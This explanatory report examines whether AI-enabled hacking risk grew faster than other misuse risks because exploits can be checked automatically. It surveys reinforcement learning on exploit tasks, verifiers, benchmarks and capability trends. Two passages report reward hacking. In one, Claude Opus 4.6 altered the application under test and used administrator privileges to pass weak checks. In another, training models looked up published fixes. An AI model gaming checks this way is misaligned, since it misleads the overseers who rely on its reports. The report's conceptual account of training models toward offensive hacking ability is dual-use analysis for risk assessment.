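# Has AI-enabled hacking grown faster than other AI misuse risks because exploits can be checked automatically?

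## The claim and the ideas it rests on

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. It is one of several misuse risks, meaning the harms expected from people who deliberately use AI to do damage. Developers and governments also watch for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and for persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe or do. Most of the systems involved are general-purpose models that also write ordinary software and answer everyday questions.

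Since 2024, many observers have come to think that AI-enabled hacking is growing faster than other AI misuse risks. A popular explanation is that a computer can tell almost at once whether a break-in worked, so a developer can let a model practise hacking over and over and reward it for succeeding. Biology experiments and propaganda campaigns cost more to run. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, says cyber threats are becoming real sooner because hacking happens entirely on computers and because "AI development rewards skills that are easy to validate".

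The claim is that between 2024 and 2026 the risk from AI-enabled hacking grew faster than the risk from other kinds of AI misuse, mainly because programs can check exploits automatically. CSIS gives two causes that are easy to confuse, which are that exploits can be checked automatically and that hacking needs no laboratory. The second could have made the risk from hacking grow faster even if automatic checking had contributed nothing to training.

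### A schematic break-in

A hypothetical small firm takes bookings through a website. The web server, the machine that runs the site, shares an internal network with the staff's computers and a database of customer records that an attacker wants.

The attacker first looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Say the booking program mishandles one unusual kind of form entry. The attacker submits such an entry and the program crashes. That entry is a proof of concept because it shows that the flaw is real, but it only breaks the website. To control the web server, the attacker needs an exploit, which is input or code that uses the vulnerability to get an effect the attacker wants.

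An attacker who can crash a program may still be far from controlling it. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026), a talk by a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, divides exploitation into stages: triggering the flaw, crashing the program, reading and writing its memory, and finally running any code the attacker likes. Brumley treats the difficulty of the target separately. A single "success rate" can hide whether a model crashed a well-defended web browser or took full control of a toy program.

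After taking control of the web server, the attacker still has no customer records. To get them, the attacker has to explore the internal network, find another weakness (perhaps an account with more access than it needs), and move to a second machine and from there to the database. Security specialists call this lateral movement. At any point, the firm's staff may notice something odd and shut the attacker out.

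A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker learns of it, they can issue a patch, a corrected version that removes the vulnerability wherever people install it. So the skill that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a defender who finds it first.

Researchers cannot let AI models attack real firms, so they test them on systems built for the purpose. In a capture-the-flag task, or CTF, the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A typical CTF covers one step of the attack described above, such as taking over the web server. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which the solver can attempt the whole attack, from the first foothold to the database.

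Both have known weaknesses. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, notes that a CTF gives the model an explicit goal, which a real attacker would have to work out alone, and that published solutions may be in the model's training data. Cyber ranges are more realistic but may contain no defenders, such as the staff in the booking-site story who might notice the attack.

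### Ability, uplift, risk and harm

Arguments about AI and hacking often slide between four different things.

Ability is what a model can do in a test. If a model takes over a copy of the booking site's server in a CTF, the result shows what it can do under those conditions, with those tools and that much computing time.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they had before. Measuring it requires human participants. In a controlled trial, some participants use the AI and others use, say, a search engine, and the researchers compare the results. A very capable model may give an expert little uplift because the expert could do the task anyway. It may also give a beginner little uplift if the beginner cannot tell which suggestions to follow.

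Misuse risk is the harm to expect from a model's abilities in practice. It depends on who has access to the model, who wants to do damage, and how good the defences are. CSIS compares the problem to a ladder leading up to a gate. The ladder is an actor's money, skills, materials and access, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. AI can add some missing rungs, but an actor whose model writes excellent propaganda may still lack an audience, and one whose model explains uranium enrichment may still lack a centrifuge. The height of the gate represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

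A little arithmetic makes the gap between ability and risk easier to see. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, break the risk from one kind of attack into the capability of the attackers, their willingness to attack, and the damage that would follow. With a term added for defences, a rough version reads:

expected harm per year = able attackers × attacks by each × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

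Suppose 100 people are able to attack, each tries twice a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubles the number of able attackers, the expected harm rises to $40 million. If defenders also use the same models to close vulnerabilities and the success rate falls to one in twenty, it drops back to $20 million, even though twice as many people are able to attack.

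Finally, harm is damage that has already happened. It can follow quickly when a scarce ability becomes common. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves). Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They take the episode as evidence that the exploits were the hard part, and that less skilled attackers could not have launched anything comparable without them. Harm can also lag far behind risk, because a dangerous ability may sit unused for years, so a year with little harm does not prove that the risk was small.

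### A high risk and a fast-growing one

The claim is about how fast the risks have grown, not how large they are. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI-assisted hacking causes 20 serious break-ins in 2024 and 80 in 2026, each costing $100 million. Suppose also that over the same period, the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that would cost $50 trillion rises from 0.10% to 0.12%.

| Invented risk | Expected harm per year, 2024 | Expected harm per year, 2026 | Growth | Increase |
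|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | $2 billion | $8 billion | 4 times | $6 billion |
| Pandemic | $50 billion | $60 billion | 1.2 times | $10 billion |

Hacking grows much faster here. Its doubling time, or how long a quantity takes to double, is 12 months, against roughly 91 for the pandemic. Hacking is still a much smaller risk, and its increase in dollars is also smaller. "Faster" in the claim means proportional growth, shown in the fourth column of the table. Someone deciding where to spend money on protection might reasonably care more about the other columns.

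People can therefore accept the claim and still worry most about something else. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all the AI leaders its reporters asked in private named a killer pathogen as the risk that worried them most. Axios calls that outcome plausible rather than likely. People can fear an unlikely event most if it would be bad enough, regardless of how fast the risk is growing.

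### Why progress may concentrate in code

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing and computer code, a stage called pretraining. For years developers improved models largely by making this stage bigger. When a bigger pretraining run yields less than it used to, more of the progress has to come from later stages, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where success can be reliably distinguished from failure. The biggest advances from this kind of training have come in "domains where answers are easily verifiable", according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by people who wrote an international AI safety report. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives three conditions for this kind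 of practice: the model can start again after each attempt, it can make many attempts, and an automated process can reward each one. Code meets all three, because a computer can run a program, test it and reset everything in moments.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, also an AI researcher, turns the idea into a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei gives five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank better and worse answers. Wei's example of a task that is hard to verify is proposing a new diet, which anyone can do in a sentence, though finding out whether the diet is good for people takes years. If the rule is right, AI will be much better at tasks that are easy to check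 than at other tasks.

It is a rule of thumb, though, and the main evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most of the benchmarks (standard tests) researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without most of the five properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have far more measurements for checkable tasks than for others. In a field where checking is slow, models might improve a good deal before anyone could measure it. This problem affects any comparison between hacking and, say, persuasion.

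### The argument in four premises

The claim breaks down into four premises:

1. The offensive cyber ability of AI models rose fast from 2024 to 2026.
2. It rose faster than their biological, chemical and persuasive ability.
3. Automatic checking is the main reason for the difference.
4. The gain in ability has raised real misuse risk.

Any one of the four premises could be false while the others are true. If only the third is false, AI-enabled hacking did grow faster, but for some other reason, and whether a task can be checked automatically would be a poor guide to which danger comes next. If only the fourth is false, the claim holds for test results but not for risk. Even together, the four premises do not quite establish the claim, because premise 2 compares abilities and the claim compares risks. A misuse risk can grow without any gain in ability if, for example, a tool becomes cheap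 and widely available.

The first premise is that AI's cyber ability has grown fast. The best evidence would be steady gains on CTFs, on cyber ranges and against real software when older and newer models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Those conditions should include the same token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write on one task, because a model often does better with a larger one. The premise would be weaker if the gains came mostly from tasks with published solutions, or if scores rose on short exercises but models still couldn't carry out whole attacks.

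The second premise is that AI's hacking ability has grown faster than the other abilities. Testing this requires measurements of all the abilities over the same years, ideally from people who test them side by side. The UK government's AI Security Institute does this kind of testing, and its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry assistance, and human influence among the areas it has tested. But the results come in different units, and nobody has a way to convert between hours of hacking work, the quality of a laboratory protocol and a shift in opinion. Clearly shorter doubling times for hacking on comparable tests would support the premise. Equally fast progress in biology would undermine it, and so would signs that the biology tests had run out of hard questions, which would make progress in biology look slower than it was.

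SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that dangerous cyber abilities came first and that biological ones are catching up. But hacking could have reached a worrying level first without growing faster, if it started from a higher point or had a lower threshold to cross.

**The third premise is that automatic checking is the main reason for the faster growth.** This is the hardest to establish, since several other explanations predict the same result. One is that hacking is entirely digital. Another is that models learn in pretraining from vast amounts of source code and from the documented kinds of flaw that exploits build on. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek's essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* credits this as well as the testability of exploits. A third is that developers have spent heavily on making models good at programming,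 for commercial reasons mostly unrelated to security.

The explanations make different predictions in some cases. If automatic checking is what matters, ability should rise fastest on the parts of hacking that are easiest to check. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan distinguishes developing an exploit offline from working inside a live network. Offline, a model can fail repeatedly until a program confirms that an exploit works. Inside a live network, one wrong move may alert the defenders and end the attempt for good. Slower progress inside live networks would fit the premise, although it might only mean that long tasks are hard. The premise also implies that AI should improve quickly at easily checked problems in biology, where the target isn't a computer. The most direct evidence would come from comparing two copies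 of a model, one trained with automatically checked hacking tasks and one trained without them. Rapid gains in hacking before developers used such training on a large scale would count against the premise.

**Premise 4: from ability to risk.** The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that recur in its members' safety policies. The first is a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second is a system that carries out an entire attack without human help. Trials showing that a model improves people's performance would be evidence of the first. Reports of real incidents could be relevant to either, especially where AI supplied a step the attackers could not have managed themselves. The risk also depends on whether open-weight models gain these abilities, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer can then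 neither monitor nor block their use.

The claim would be weaker if only trusted users had access to the strongest models, if defenders gained as much from them as attackers do, or if criminals already had easier ways to break into systems and little use for better exploits. A rising count of attacks would be weaker evidence than it seems, because better detection also raises the count.

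## How a successful exploit becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning requires judging every attempt a model makes, and a large training run produces far more attempts than people could judge. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the LLM-Core team at the Chinese electronics and car maker Xiaomi, describes training steps of about 25,000 attempts each. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the developer uses the result as the reward.

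### What makes a good verifier

Two of the properties on Wei's list apply directly to a training reward: the check should be fast and faithful to the real goal. Three more matter at this scale. The check should be cheap, because at $1 a check, each of Xiaomi's training steps would cost an extra $25,000. It should be repeatable, giving the same verdict every time it runs on the same attempt. And it has to be available for many different tasks, or the model may memorise the few it trains on.

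Flag matching is the simplest check in hacking. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the verifier compares the string that the model submits with the correct flag. This takes a fraction of a second and always gives the same result. A correct flag is good evidence of a break-in if the model had no other way to get it. Tasks are harder to produce. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* that setting up one old competition challenge can take an experienced person up to an hour. They had a language model do most of the work and produced 658 challenges.

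Another check uses a memory-error detector, a tool that developers build into a program so that it stops and prints a report whenever it misuses its memory. The report confirms that the model's input triggered a bug, which makes the input a proof of concept, but it doesn't confirm an exploit. Reading the report takes very little computing, and models have tens of thousands of recorded bugs to practise on.

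A verifier can also test whether the model has gained administrator access to a machine. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) put a random secret in a file that only the administrator can read. A model that returns the secret must have gained that access. The secret changes on every run, so memorising an old one doesn't help. Their software generates practice machines from ten templates and varies the names, passwords and file locations each time. Real attackers want administrator access, so this test is closer to a real attack than checking for a crash.

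The table compares these checks with two from other areas of misuse: testing whether a laboratory protocol works, and testing whether a message changed someone's opinion.

| What the verifier checks | Cheap? | Fast? | Repeatable? | Many tasks? | Faithful to the real goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Yes | Under a second | Yes | Hundreds | Fairly: shows a break-in to a prepared system |
| Crash confirmed by a detector | Yes | Seconds | Yes | Tens of thousands | Partly: attacker may still lack control |
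| Administrator access | Yes | Seconds | Yes | As many as the templates allow | Mostly: a real step in many attacks |
| Wet-lab protocol | No: staff and materials | Days or weeks | Partly: results vary | Few | Yes, if someone runs the experiment |
| Changed opinion | No: needs participants | Minutes to months | Partly: people differ | Many | Partly: survey answers may not last |

The last two rows are rough judgements, though *MiMo-V2.6* lists scientific research among the areas where reliable checking during training is hard. Hacking's advantage is mostly in the first four columns. A laboratory experiment may well be the most faithful check in the table, but nobody can run 25,000 of them within a few hours.

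Developers can replace a slow check with a faster substitute. Experts could read a protocol instead of carrying it out. When the check depends on people's opinions, a second model can learn to predict what people prefer and supply the reward, an approach that Normann and colleagues contrast with automatic verification. These substitutes are only as accurate as the experts' or the model's guesses.

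### From verdicts to learning

A verdict has no effect until a training method turns it into changes in the model. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the verifier scores each attempt. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, describe the main idea as comparing each attempt with the average of its group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's "advantage":

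advantage = (reward for this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to break into a copy of the booking site's server. Four succeed and receive a reward of 1, and the other 12 receive 0. The mean reward is 4/16, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantage is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, for each successful attempt and (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58, for each failed one.

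Training then makes the model slightly more likely to produce the text it wrote in the four successful attempts, including its commands, and slightly less likely to produce the text it wrote in the 12 failed ones. It reinforces every step in a successful attempt equally, including useless steps. Over many tasks, though, useful steps should appear in successful attempts more often than useless ones, and so be reinforced more.

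A rare success counts for more. If only one of the 16 attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +3.87.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers usually add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all 16 succeed. Xiaomi discards both kinds of group. Like Normann and colleagues, it also skips dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages in the first example would be +0.75 and −0.25, and those in a group where every attempt fails would still be zero.

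All-fail groups are common when a task is hard. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, about 85% of its groups of 16 will contain no success. At 0.1%, the figure is about 98%. RLVR therefore works best on tasks that a model can already do occasionally. Developers often start by training the model to imitate successful attempts, so that it succeeds often enough for RLVR to be worthwhile.

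What a model learned in pretraining largely determines which tasks it can sometimes solve, and so which tasks it can start practicing on. Automatic checking and a large supply of code to learn from may each have been much less useful without the other. This complicates the third premise, that automatic checking is the main reason hacking ability grew faster.

### Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6

*MiMo-V2.6* gives an unusually detailed public account of how a major model practised hacking during training. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of the model's two versions, as an open-weight model in September 2026. At the time, it had the highest score of any open-weight model on an index of general ability run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026).

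Only 4% of the reinforcement learning tasks were in cyber security. Coding made up 68%, visual design 13%, general tool use 12% and following long contexts 3%. Each training step had 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, which works out to roughly 60 hacking tasks and 1,000 hacking attempts per step.

The hacking tasks came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. OSS-Fuzz supplied tens of thousands of bugs that people had confirmed. In each task, the model gets a project's source code, a working copy of the program and a description of one bug, and has to produce an input that triggers the bug.

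A crash alone doesn't show that the model triggered the original bug, because the model may be able to crash a complex program in dozens of other ways. Xiaomi's verifier therefore compares the crash with the memory-error report on the original bug. The model's input passes only if it causes the same type of error at the same place in the project's code. Comparing these short pieces of text takes little compute and gives the same answer every time.

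Xiaomi had considered older ways of checking, such as the one used by CyberGym, a benchmark with similar tasks. CyberGym runs the model's input on the program before and after the developers' fix, and accepts the input if it crashes only the earlier version. But if the fix was incomplete, a correct input crashes both versions and fails the check. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. Xiaomi decided against using a language model as the judge because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

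The matching rule makes the task less realistic. The task description comes from the same error report as the verifier's two facts, so it specifies exactly what kind of error to cause and in which function. Someone searching for a zero-day has no such description. Xiaomi's model was trained to reach a known bug, which is a useful part of hacking but doesn't include finding the bug or turning it into an exploit.

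The scores below compare MiMo-V2.6-Pro with its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

| Test | What it measures | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Triggering known bugs in real software | 40.0 | 94.0 |
| ExploitGym | Developing exploits that do more than crash a program | 0.2 | 17.8 |
| ExploitBench | Progress through the stages of exploitation | 16.6 | 47.9 |
| DeepSWE | Long software development tasks | 19.0 | 71.9 |

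These are large gains, but the table compares two generations of model and does not isolate the effect of the cyber training. The newer model's training also included examples of AI agents at work, a great deal of coding practice, and a final stage in which it learned from several specialist models. Any of these could have made it better at hacking. The score on DeepSWE, which has nothing to do with breaking into systems, rose by almost as many points as the score on CyberGym. (Xiaomi also corrected some faulty CyberGym tasks using its own matching rule, so its CyberGym scores may not be comparable with other developers' results.)

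On DeepSWE, roughly three-quarters of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's improvement over V2.5-Pro came before reinforcement learning started. V2.5-Pro scored 19.0, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 58.4 at the start of reinforcement learning and reached 72.6 during it. Much of the improvement in the hacking scores could also have come before this stage.

The smaller version, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, scored 95.1 on CyberGym, slightly higher than Pro, but only 6.0 on ExploitGym. CyberGym closely resembles the practice tasks, and both models are near the top of its scale. Writing a working exploit seems to depend more on something other than this practice, perhaps a model's size or general ability.

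Xiaomi also ran a smaller experiment that comes much closer to isolating the effect of practice. The company first trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, to imitate examples that MiMo had generated. It then gave separate copies reinforcement learning in one area each. The hacking copy practised on about 1,000 tasks of the kind described above. On Xiaomi's own test of such tasks, the original model scored 5.7, rising to 31.3 after imitation and 47.0 after reinforcement learning. Since all the copies started from the same imitation-trained model, the last 15.7 points can be attributed to hacking practice.

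On equivalent tests in their own areas, the coding copy gained 8.3 points, and the office-work and web-design copies each gained 8.4. The hacking copy gained the most, as one would expect if reliable verdicts speed up learning, but it also started from the lowest score, and a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. The other three results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Those copies improved by about the same amount, even though only the coding copy's rewards came from tests that a computer could run. The rewards for office work came from judging against written criteria, and those for web design came from visual grading. At least in this experiment, the model could learn well enough from these softer kinds of checking.

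### Training by imitation

Researchers can use a verifier without reinforcement learning. They have one model attempt many tasks, use the verifier to filter out the failed attempts, and train a second model to reproduce the successful ones. The second model does not attempt the tasks itself during this training.

Zhuo and colleagues built their CTF-Dojo system this way. Two large open-weight models worked on the 658 competition challenges, sometimes with hints from solutions that human players had published. The models captured the flag in 1,006 attempts, covering 274 of the challenges. The researchers kept 486 of these attempts, at most two per challenge, and used them to train Qwen3 models of three sizes. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, improved its average score on three CTF benchmarks from 22.0% to 31.9%. Performance rose almost linearly with the number of training examples.

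*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no real target systems. The researchers collected 6,188 published solutions to CTF challenges. One language model then played a contestant while another played the computer, inventing plausible responses to the contestant's commands and occasionally giving hints. The researchers kept only attempts that ended with the right flag. Because the computer was simulated, a correct flag did not prove that the commands would have worked on a real one. Training on 9,464 of these simulated attempts raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's score from 22.0% to 33.4%.

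Cyber-Zero is evidence that models can improve at hacking without having real exploits confirmed. Its gain was slightly larger than CTF-Dojo's. Real verification may have made each example more useful, since CTF-Dojo came within 1.5 points of Cyber-Zero with about a twentieth as many examples. But the comparison is loose because the projects also differed in other ways, including which models produced the examples.

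Neither project used reinforcement learning, although Zhuo and colleagues call it a natural next step for CTF-Dojo. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), a study of models that write exploits for publicly listed vulnerabilities, also relied on imitation and left RLVR for future work.

### Training by trial and error

Kong and colleagues trained Pentest-R1 from a model with 8 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first stage, the model worked through more than 500 written walkthroughs of hacking exercises and was rewarded for predicting the expert's next command. This is close to imitation, since the model didn't have to break into anything to earn the reward. In the second stage, it practised on live CTFs. It received a reward of 1 for capturing the flag, small rewards for commands that ran properly, and small penalties for commands that failed.

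The model solved eight of the 33 hacking tasks in AutoPenBench (24.2%), up from one (3.0%). On Cybench, it solved six of 40 tasks (15.0%), up from three (7.5%). Because these numbers are small and the model had three tries at each task, luck could explain some of the difference, particularly on Cybench.

With either stage alone, the model reached 9.1% on AutoPenBench. Ordinary imitation of the same walkthroughs left it at its starting score of 3.0%. Imitation worked much better in CTF-Dojo, so it may have failed here more because of the examples than the method. Kong's team had to use a language model to reconstruct the human experts' thinking, while CTF-Dojo's examples recorded a model's own reasoning as it worked.

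Normann and colleagues ran more trials on a narrower skill, privilege escalation, in which an attacker who already has an ordinary account on a machine tries to become its administrator. They trained a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 successful attempts by a stronger model. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on automatically generated machines, using the secret file as the verifier. Finally, they tested it ten times on each of 12 scenarios kept out of training. A run counted as a success if the model gained administrator access within 20 rounds of interaction.

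The untrained model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Imitation raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger commercial model, succeeded every time. Training the small model cost an estimated $121.

This is good evidence that automatically checked practice can improve a hacking skill, but imitation added 38 points and reinforcement learning only 14. The new ability was also narrow. Ten of the 12 scenarios involved types of weakness the model had seen in training, though with different details, and it solved all ten in every run. It succeeded in only two of ten runs on a scenario whose type of weakness the researchers had deliberately left out of training. A larger open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, solved that scenario every time without any of this training. Normann's team suggests that the small model lacked the relevant background knowledge, and that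 reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour a model already has.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward in Normann and colleagues' study depended on gaining administrator access, with small adjustments for efficiency and correct tool use, but not on stealth. Nobody monitors a practice machine, so an attempt that would have set off every alarm in a real company receives about the same reward as one that would have gone unnoticed. This kind of training therefore does not encourage a model to avoid detection.

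Training also leaves out choosing a target, because the practice tasks supply one. Criminals have to decide which company is worth attacking and what to take once they are inside. The results of those decisions may take weeks to appear, and it is hard to see what a program could check in the meantime.

The other big omission is defenders, so a model can get very good at breaking into machines that no one is actively defending. The booking site's staff could shut an attacker out halfway through, but a practice machine stays as it is until the attempt ends, when the software restores it for the next one.

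These gaps partly reflect how much effort developers have put into their training environments, so they may shrink. To fill some of them, developers could add monitoring software to a practice network and subtract points for every alert, or use another model as the defender. A program could then check for stealth. But the check would only be as accurate as the simulation, and a model might learn to avoid that particular monitoring software without becoming any harder to catch elsewhere.

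### When the verdict is wrong

A wrong verdict does the most damage on hard tasks. If all 16 attempts in the example group fail, correct verdicts teach the model nothing. But if the verifier accepts one of those failures by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice that of each real success in the original example, and training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepted. Rejecting a real success also does harm. If the verifier rejects one of the four in the original example, that attempt's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.48, and training makes the correct approach less likely.

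Capable models can find these mistakes on their own. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) measured it by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to look for a common type of web vulnerability in 27 real applications. They did not train the model, but they varied how its claims were checked. The simplest automatic check, which tested only whether the model's code ran in a web browser, passed 111 claimed vulnerabilities, of which only 10 were real. Among other things, the model had altered the application it was testing and used administrator privileges that an attacker would not have. A stricter check, which replayed each claim on a fresh copy of the application with only an attacker's privileges, passed 14 claims, all of them real.

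A developer who used the simple check as a training reward would have given 91% of the rewards to false claims. A program can check a web vulnerability of this kind in seconds, but making the result reliable took much more engineering.

Training can also go wrong when the check behind the reward is accurate but covers too little. Some researchers reward models for locating flawed code without attacking it, as in *Antares* (2026), which computes the reward from the model's search through a project's files. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) tested a reward for this kind of work based only on whether the model was right to call a piece of code vulnerable. The model drifted towards calling everything vulnerable. When shown the flawed and corrected versions of the same code, it called both vulnerable in 31.7% of cases, compared with 19.0% when the reward also depended on citing evidence and naming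 the type of flaw.

Extra incentives can also backfire. Normann and colleagues added a bonus for gaining administrator access in fewer rounds. After 1,000 training steps, the model with the bonus succeeded on 75% of unfamiliar practice machines, compared with 83% for the model without it. The bonus had encouraged the model to try familiar exploits before looking for any sign that they would work.

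Sometimes the task itself is faulty. While preparing CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues found four bugs in the archive they were using, and some stored flags were wrong. If the stored flag is wrong, a model that solves the challenge gets no reward. *Cyber-Zero* reports problems in about 6% of the challenges in existing CTF benchmarks.

Xiaomi worked to prevent reward hacking, mainly in its coding tasks, where models had been looking up published fixes instead of writing their own. It removed leftover solutions from the practice environments and cut off their internet access. It then had another AI agent search for remaining loopholes, and repeated the process until the agent found none. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run. With 25,000 attempts per training step, that could still mean almost 500 confirmed cases per step.

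## Growth on isolated hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, so its records span the whole period the claim is about. Much of the evidence for the first premise, that hacking ability rose fast, comes from AISI's "narrow cyber suite", a set of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). These test skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation and attacks on badly designed encryption.

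### Scores on capture-the-flag tasks

AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. By July 2026 the suite had 96 tasks, and AISI used 70 of them to compare newer models with older ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown:

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little cyber security | 18 |
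| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model attempts each task several times. If it finds the flag in three of five attempts, it scores 60% on that task. Its score for a level is the average of its scores on the tasks in that level. This subset has only eight expert tasks, so a single task can move the expert score by 12.5 points.

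In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. The figure was just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. (The level names are loose. That report describes an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience.)

No model could complete an expert-level hacking task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time. The model could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times what AISI allows on the two easier levels.

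OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos Preview within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's expert-level scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The 2.8-point gap between the top two models means little, since Mythos Preview's score differs by more than four points between the two reports. Both models scored more than 16 points above the other two.

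Outside AISI, the best-known test of this kind is Cybench, the public benchmark Kong and colleagues used to test Pentest-R1. In December 2024, US AISI (2024), the American government's counterpart to the British institute, used it to test OpenAI's o1. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a security company that runs hacking tests on new models, describes Cybench as commonly used across the industry and points to it as the first clear sign of the upward trend. By early 2026, the strongest models were solving nearly all of its tasks, so their scores no longer distinguished them.

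### From success rates to a time horizon

Scores on any fixed set of tasks eventually reach the same limit as Cybench, because a percentage can't rise above 100. It is also hard to compare a ten-point gain on apprentice tasks with a ten-point gain on expert ones. The time horizon instead puts all tasks on one scale, the time a human expert would need to complete them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the method for software engineering, and AISI and others have applied it to hacking.

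The first step is to find out how long each task takes a person. Researchers time skilled professionals where they can and ask experts to estimate the rest. The model then attempts every task several times, around eight in METR's case according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Its chance of success usually falls as the human time rises, and the researchers fit a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

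chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%.

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and b equal to 1 has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A second model with the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve, with b equal to 0.6, has an 80% horizon of only six minutes. A horizon therefore means little without the success rate it refers to.

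According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The last step is to plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates. If the horizon grows exponentially, the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. A doubling time converts into yearly growth like this:

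growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year. It grows 4.3-fold if the doubling time is 5.7 months, and 5.9-fold if it is 4.7 months. Over two years, an 8-month doubling time produces eightfold growth, and a 4.7-month doubling time produces about 34-fold growth.

All of this assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. That is only roughly true: AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that are quick for people and easily complete some that people find hard. The best check is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalysed METR's 228 software tasks. It found that human time was a good guide to difficulty for AI overall, but that the relationship had a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress could therefore seem to speed up or slow down as a model's horizon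 passes through that range, because of the scale rather than the model.

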